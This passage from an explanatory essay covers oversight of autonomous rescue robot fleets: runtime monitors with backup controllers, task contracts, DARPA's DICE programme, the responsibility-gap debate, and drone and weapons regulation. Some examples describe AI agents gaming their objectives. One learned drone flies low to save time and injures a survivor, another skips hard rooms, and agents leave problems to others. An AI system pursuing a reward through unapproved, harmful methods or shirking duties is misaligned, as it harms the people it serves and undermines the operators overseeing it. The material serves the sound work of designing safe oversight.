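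The results depended on people as well as the rules. When Chen and colleagues removed the human checks in another test, the average number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4, and the rated quality of the plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9. A plan can follow every rule about order and still be bad, for example if it uses water on an electrical fire. The operator in the 11-minute mission also made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds, so the fleet did not run by itself.

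Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two drones, four wheeled robots and two robots with legs in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. Three operators supervised them and made about 50 inputs per trial. The robots completed every task. In one episode, a wheeled robot that was fighting a fire found an injured person, but its group was not equipped for the rescue. The central program assigned the rescue to another group, which carried it out after putting out its own fire.

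The system assumes that every robot can always communicate and that basic actions, such as fetching water, work reliably. Neither is likely in a collapsed warehouse. Chen and colleagues suggest that robots that lose contact meet at agreed places and times to exchange data, but this would delay any change that needs approval.

The wording of a rule can also have unwanted effects. The rule "If the relay fails, another agent eventually takes over" permits a gap of any length, because "eventually" sets no deadline. The rule "There is always a relay" permits no gap, even when a survivor urgently needs supplies. A leader who would accept two minutes without a relay needs a version of the logic that can express time limits.

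### A monitor with a simpler controller in reserve

A drone can fly into a wall while following an acceptable plan. The Simplex architecture, described in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), guards against this by pairing an unverified high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches control to the backup when the machine nears an unsafe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the backup doesn't have to be able to do the same job. If C's learned scouting takes it too near a wall, the backup only has to stop the drone and make it hover.

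The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose C flies at 10 metres a second, and the backup needs half a second to react and then slows the drone by 4 metres a second every second. C travels 5 metres before braking and 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch to the backup at least 17.5 metres from the wall. If engineers can guarantee only half that deceleration, the distance grows to 30 metres, and the monitor will interrupt C in many streets where it could have flown safely.

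An unverified controller can act freely only in situations from which engineers have shown that a backup controller can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that widens this range by choosing among several backups according to the conditions. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults and when the unverified controller had learned by imitation.

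Most such monitors check for dangers like collisions. The one in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command would leave the mission achievable, given its remaining checkpoints, restricted areas and budget. Suppose C has 20 minutes of battery power and must keep 8 for a delivery and 6 for the flight home. A command to scout for another 10 minutes poses no risk of collision, but the monitor would reject it because C would then need 24 minutes of power.

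A fleet needs both kinds of check, and they can conflict. If C is the relay and its backup makes it land, C is safe, but A and B may lose their link to the leader. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which agent will take over a required role if a monitor takes the agent in that role out of service.

### Replacing an agent while its obligations stay fixed

An assume-guarantee contract separates a job from the agent that does it by stating what any agent doing the job may rely on and what it must deliver. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) develops such contracts for mixed teams that learn by trial and error. Each contract specifies a subtask, its place in the order of subtasks, a time limit, a required probability of success and how the team chooses the next subtask.

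A's contract might require the supplies to reach building 4 within 15 minutes in 95% of attempts, assuming the doorway is clear. When A fails, C can take over if tests show that it meets the same requirement under the same assumption. The other agents need no new instructions, because they can expect the same result. If C succeeds in only 90% of attempts, it does not qualify unless the leader accepts a lower figure.

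Each subtask needs a high success rate when a mission has several steps. If three subtasks must be completed in sequence and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 86% of the time. To reach 95% overall, each subtask must succeed about 98.3% of the time. Klukas and Neary's method adjusts these required rates during training, assigns each subtask to an agent, and trains the agents that don't meet them.

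The demonstration used a simulated maze where a king, a knight and a rook, each moving as in chess, had to press plates that open gates. At one point the king's estimated success rate on the first plate was 1%. The program switched to another route and later reassigned two of its plates to the knight because the agents first assigned to them kept failing. The required success rate for each plate stayed between 97% and 100%, and the final team got the king to the throne in the recorded run. In three other simulated games, teams trained this way succeeded in all their final tests, with five random seeds per game.

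Filling one contract can break another, since C cannot both deliver supplies and relay at once. Klukas and Neary prevent these conflicts with a list of allowed assignments, so the program cannot give the knight two plates that the team must hold down at the same time. In the example fleet, the list would show that C's move leaves no one to fill the relay contract, even though it raises the auction's total.

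The evidence comes only from games on a grid. The success rates are estimates from trial runs, not proven minimums, and the teams worked on one subtask at a time. The method also assumes that idle agents do not get in the way of active ones, which is doubtful for drones waiting in a narrow street.

### DARPA's plan for bounded emergence

DARPA wants to find out whether limits can work in far larger groups. *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) invites research teams to build collectives of different AI agents that organise themselves without a central planner. DARPA wants emergent behaviour to stay within bounds while agents remain free to discover new courses of action. DICE is a plan and has no results yet. DARPA told bidders to budget for a start in February 2027.

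| Phase | Length | Simulated agents | Messages per mission | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 | Comparison with a centrally directed team |
| 2 | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 | Resistance to hostile or compromised agents |
| 3 | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million | Scale |

To reach phase 3, the last phase, the agents will have to adapt with far fewer messages. In phase 1, the number of messages needed to recover from a failure may grow with the square of the number of agents. At that rate, 100,000 agents could need roughly 10 billion messages, so DARPA wants the number in phase 3 to grow only in proportion to the number of agents. One of DARPA's examples resembles the partial auction after A's failure, in which the remaining agents bid only for A's task.

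DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* says the agency expects statistical guarantees of control rather than strict determinism. Agents should stay aligned with the mission and their roles within certain bounds, but they need not produce one predictable outcome. If each agent had a 99.9% chance of keeping to its role, at least one agent in a group of 500 would stray about 39% of the time, and an average of 100 would stray in a group of 100,000. That failure rate may be acceptable for a search pattern, but a ban on entering an unsafe building needs a separate check that doesn't depend on averages.

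DICE also excludes trials on physical machines, so even a complete success would not show how the methods cope with rubble, worn motors and real radio links. After a person assigns the mission, the collective is supposed to work without continuous human intervention. The programme therefore tests limits set in advance, and will show little about how well people approve changes during the mission.

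### Can limits cover strategies that nobody foresaw?

A list of forbidden methods will always be incomplete. Miller points out that football rule books don't generally ban guns on the field, because players share an understanding of what is acceptable that extends far beyond the rules. A machine has such background knowledge only if somebody builds it in, and Miller describes encoding a complete and consistent set of it as a major challenge. Agents can also get around a defence against one method by finding another. When the hiders in the hide-and-seek game locked the ramps away, the seekers learned to reach the shelter by riding on top of a box.

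Limits can, however, restrict effects even when nobody has predicted the methods. A rule that no seeker may enter the shelter covers ramps, boxes and anything else a seeker might try. In the warehouse district, a rule that drones must stay at least 5 metres from people applies whether C is sweeping, scouting or doing something no engineer anticipated. A monitor can enforce this rule using only the positions of drones and people, without an explanation of C's strategy.

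This reply is convincing only for harms that somebody has named and that the fleet can measure. When B and C hover near A and drown out a trapped person's calls, they break no rule about distance. A drone that skips the hard rooms also breaks no ban, because the harm comes from what it doesn't do. The leader would need to add a duty, such as inspecting every room or reporting why one was skipped.

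Tighter limits also block useful strategies. The 5-metre rule, for example, would stop a drone from lowering a radio to a survivor. A leader can therefore keep outright bans few and require the fleet to ask before trying unfamiliar behaviour, even if it breaks no rule. If engineers had never tested two drones hovering so close to A, then B and C would have to ask first, and the leader might think of the noise.

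## Who may authorise a change, and who answers for it?

A fleet that requests approval before trying something unfamiliar must ask someone with the authority to give it. The mission leader's screen may show an "accept" button for a change the leader has no authority to approve, and even a change within the leader's authority may break the law.

### Permission, authority and responsibility

Technical permission is what the software lets a person do. Organisational authority is the decision-making power that an employer or commander has given that person. Legal responsibility covers the duties the law places on people and organisations, and the consequences of failing to meet them.

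Suppose a second rescue team has begun to use drone C's radio relay. The scheduling program proposes sending C to deliver supplies and asks the mission leader for approval. The leader could send C with one tap, because the program checks only that the leader has logged in. But under the fire service's orders for the day, only the incident commander, who is in charge of both teams, may withdraw equipment they share. The leader has no authority to approve the change, even though the program would accept it, and should pass the request to the commander. The program could send the request to the commander itself if the table that specifies when the fleet must ask for approval also specified whom to ask.

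The opposite mismatch causes delays. The incident commander may have the authority but no login, so C waits while somebody relays the decision by voice. An organisation can avoid this by naming a deputy for each kind of decision and giving the decision-maker and the deputy access before launch.

A machine's abilities are a poor guide to what it should be allowed to do. In the Australian Army project covered by *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, people set the order of movements and the surveillance priorities, and the robots may vary that order as conditions change. According to the article, the robots' functions and capabilities limit how far they can vary it. These technical limits would let a drone fly over a hospital if it were able to.

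### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break the usual link between control and blame. People normally hold a machine's user responsible for harm because the user knows roughly what the machine will do and can control it. If the machine is faulty, they blame the manufacturer. But a machine that changes its behaviour through experience may act in ways that neither the user nor the manufacturer could have predicted. It would be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine cannot bear blame itself. Society then has to give up such machines or accept some harm for which nobody is responsible.

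Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make its own choices, the officer who sent it didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

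A rescue service can reject that conclusion for its own drones, because it doesn't send them out to kill. It still owes people an answer when a drone injures a survivor. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a literature review for a Dutch project on teams of people and drone swarms, describes how they may not get one. Designers say they built only an early version, testers say the system met its requirements, managers say they relied on experts, and operators say the system acted by itself.

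Longo also draws on work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who split the problem into four gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the decision to those involved, no public body that can explain it to citizens, or nobody with enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. These gaps need different remedies. A good log may provide an explanation when nobody is to blame, or when the person to blame can't explain the decision.

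### The reply from meaningful human control

In their influential paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can remain responsible for a system without steering or predicting its every movement, if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts of the situation. Tracing requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

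Suppose the leader wants survivors reached quickly and unharmed. A drone that always takes the fastest route, whatever lies below, fails the tracking condition even if the leader can stop it. It would come closer to meeting the condition if it kept away from unstable walls, even if nobody were watching.

Requiring a human to approve a change does not by itself provide meaningful control. According to research cited by Longo, an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. An overseer who lacks these may become what M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure of the wider system because they were closest to it.

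### An approved goal and a harmful method

We can test both positions on a case where the leader approved the goal but not the method. The leader tells the fleet to reach everyone in the warehouse district within the hour, and accepts a notice that C will scout ahead of ground robot A. C learned in the simulator to save time by flying low. In the district, it flies under a damaged canopy, and the air from its rotors shakes loose a roofing sheet, which breaks a survivor's arm. No designer wrote an instruction to fly low, and the notice did not mention it.

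Who should answer for the injury depends on what people knew and did before the flight, although this at first looks like the case Matthias had in mind.

| Before the flight | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Engineers had seen C fly low in the simulator and left it out of the notice | The engineers, and whoever approved the notice |
| The notice warned that nobody had tested C near damaged buildings, and the leader had time to refuse | The leader, and the organisation if it allowed untested behaviour |
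| The organisation gave the leader ten seconds to decide | Mainly the organisation |
| Nobody had seen C fly low, and reasonable tests would not have revealed it | Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the organisation still owes an explanation |

The tracking condition fails in every row. The leader was hurrying to keep people safe, but C's reward counted only how many people the fleet reached, and its sensors could not detect loose roofing. The tracing condition may hold in the first row, where the engineers understood the danger, but it fails in the last. Meaningful human control therefore gives the organisation a reason to keep C away from damaged buildings until C responds to the danger and somebody understands how it behaves there, but it does not guarantee that somebody is to blame after every accident.

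An organisation can satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming an engineer who supposedly understands the system, and then blame that engineer for everything. The remedy is to give the engineer time, test results and the power to stop a launch.

The broadest version of the responsibility-gap argument does not hold. Engineers may be unable to predict the particular method a system will use, but they know that learned policies can fail outside the simulator, so somebody can answer for launching one without field trials. The argument still applies to harm that careful testing would have missed. A law can require an organisation to pay compensation for such harm without proof of fault, but this does not settle who, if anyone, deserves blame.

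### Rules for weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as issued in January 2023, applies to the department's own organisations and forces. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not unarmed machines such as search drones. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits must stop or request further input from its operator.

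The directive also requires renewed testing when a weapon's software or operating state changes, including through machine learning. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets can require a new review by senior officials. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not specify how much judgement is "appropriate", because that depends on the weapon and the situation.

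Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that no international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although existing humanitarian law applies to them. A UN weapons conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The convention under which the conference met has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

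Such an instrument might follow the experts' provisional *Rolling text* (December 2025), under which states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters, including by learning during the mission, without human intervention. States should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

Much depends on the word "significantly". If a drone takes over a lost drone's target, as Auterion says its software allows, the list of targets stays the same. Choosing a target outside the list would surely be significant. It is less clear whether a group may extend its search by two kilometres after finding nothing.

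The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript from that day, Türkiye understood a paragraph on human control to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person authorised earlier, and understood the report to create no new legal duties. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had pushed through far-reaching changes at the last minute, and Russia argued that each state should choose its own forms of human control. States can therefore agree on the same text and still permit very different fleets.

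In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross supported an earlier draft's requirements for predictability and traceability but wanted stricter rules. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian bus carrying troops, by contrast, may return to civilian use before a weapon strikes it.

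The December 2025 text says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals cannot transfer responsibility to machines. This rules out the machine itself, one of Sparrow's three candidates for responsibility. The text requires a human chain of command to help identify the people responsible, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between a commander and a programmer.

### Rules for civilian machines, AI systems and drones

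The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, mainly to manufacturers. It exempts weapons and means of transport by air, so it is more relevant to ground robot A than to the drones. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year.

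Where an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisor, the regulation requires a function that sends that person information and warnings of danger. The supervisor may use this function only to stop or restart the machine remotely, or to move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate while the function is inactive. Under a strict reading, A would have to stop whenever rubble blocked its radio link. The regulation treats machines as products, so it doesn't settle which of several robots may take over a role or who in a fire service may approve the change.

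Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act counts emergency dispatch and patient triage as high-risk uses. A program that decides which survivor gets help first would probably be high-risk, while one that only chooses a drone's route might not be. Systems built only for military use are exempt. When a system changes substantially in a way its provider did not plan for, it needs a new assessment. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not require one, even if the system makes them by learning in use. If C learned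 to scout before its provider sold it, scouting would be part of the original product, and this rule would not apply.

Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An organisation should check the latest consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

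Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule for small civilian drones, one person may not pilot more than one drone at a time without a waiver. Suppose B and C have separate pilots, one pilot is called away, and the fleet proposes that the other take over both drones. If the service flies under Part 107 and has no waiver, the change is illegal even if the software allows it and the fire chief agrees.

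Part 107 of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules limits how many drones a person may fly at once, but it has no specific test for a drone that has learned a new way to search. A pilot with a waiver to fly two drones may still be unable to judge what the drones are doing. Public agencies can also apply to fly under separate authorisations. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for flights beyond the operator's sight, which would let one person oversee several highly automated drones.

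### Dividing responsibility without losing it

No single rule identifies everyone who should answer for C's low flight. Longo suggests a table that matches each person's responsibility to their actual ability and authority. The table for the injury from the roofing sheet might look like this.

| Role | What the person or organisation answers for |
|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Showing that C's scouting had no field trials near damaged buildings |
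| Operator | Watching C and stopping it when the danger became visible |
| Mission commander | The one-hour goal and the level of risk that it justified |
| Organisation | Training, staffing and the decision to allow learned behaviour |

The mission leader in the example fleet is both operator and commander, so the same person watches two drones and a robot and judges whether the goal justifies a risk. Longo offers the table as an example and reports no trial of it, so its effect on accidents or disputes is unknown. Shared responsibility can also make people less careful, as happened in the teams of AI agents where each member left problems to the others. Each decision therefore needs one named person, even when several people answer for what led up to it.

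A log can help to assign blame fairly, but it can also mislead if it omits relevant facts. In one experiment that Longo cites, a system estimated people's heart rates from drone footage. Its overall error was 14.3 beats a minute, and it failed in a third of recordings. If the mission leader put a survivor in a low-priority group after such a failure, a log entry that read only "leader approved low priority" would make the leader look careless. The entry should also record that the reading failed and whether the screen displayed the failure.

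Longo recommends recording the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome. Reviewers can then tell whether an operator was overloaded or poorly trained, knowingly broke a rule, or reasonably disagreed with it. The first case calls for better staffing or training, the second for discipline, and the third for a debate about the rule. Someone who reads the records also needs the power to act on them. An operator gains very little from seeing why the program ranked a survivor low if they cannot challenge the ranking.

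### The minimum record of a decision

The record below continues the example of the second rescue team that uses C's relay. The mission leader receives the fleet's notice, sees that the relay is shared and passes the request to the incident commander.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | C leaves the radio relay to deliver medical supplies to building 4. B continues its survey. |
| Evidence shown | A has sent no message for 3 minutes. The score would rise from 15 to 17, without counting the relay's value. The second team uses the relay. Nobody has tested the radio network without C. |
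| Person | The incident commander, by name, at the mission leader's request |
| Authority | The day's orders on shared equipment |
| Limits | C may leave only after the second team confirms another radio link. It must be back by 14:50. |
| Time | Request at 14:32, approval at 14:34, departure at 14:35 |
| Outcome | C delivered the supplies at 14:44 and returned at 14:48. A regained contact at 14:41 and was still carrying the original supplies. |

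The program should save every item known before C moves, so that nobody can make the reasons look better afterwards. It should add later events as new entries without overwriting the old ones. It should also record refusals and requests that expire unanswered, because a delayed delivery can kill someone too. When the fleet makes a change under an approval given before launch, the record should name the person who gave it and state the limits they set.

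C's delivery turned out to be unnecessary, since A still had the original supplies. But A was silent at 14:34, and the second team had to confirm another link before C left. A reviewer who saw only the outcome, not the full record, might blame the incident commander for leaving the relay empty. A fairer criticism, which the record also supports, is that nobody had tested B's connection without C.
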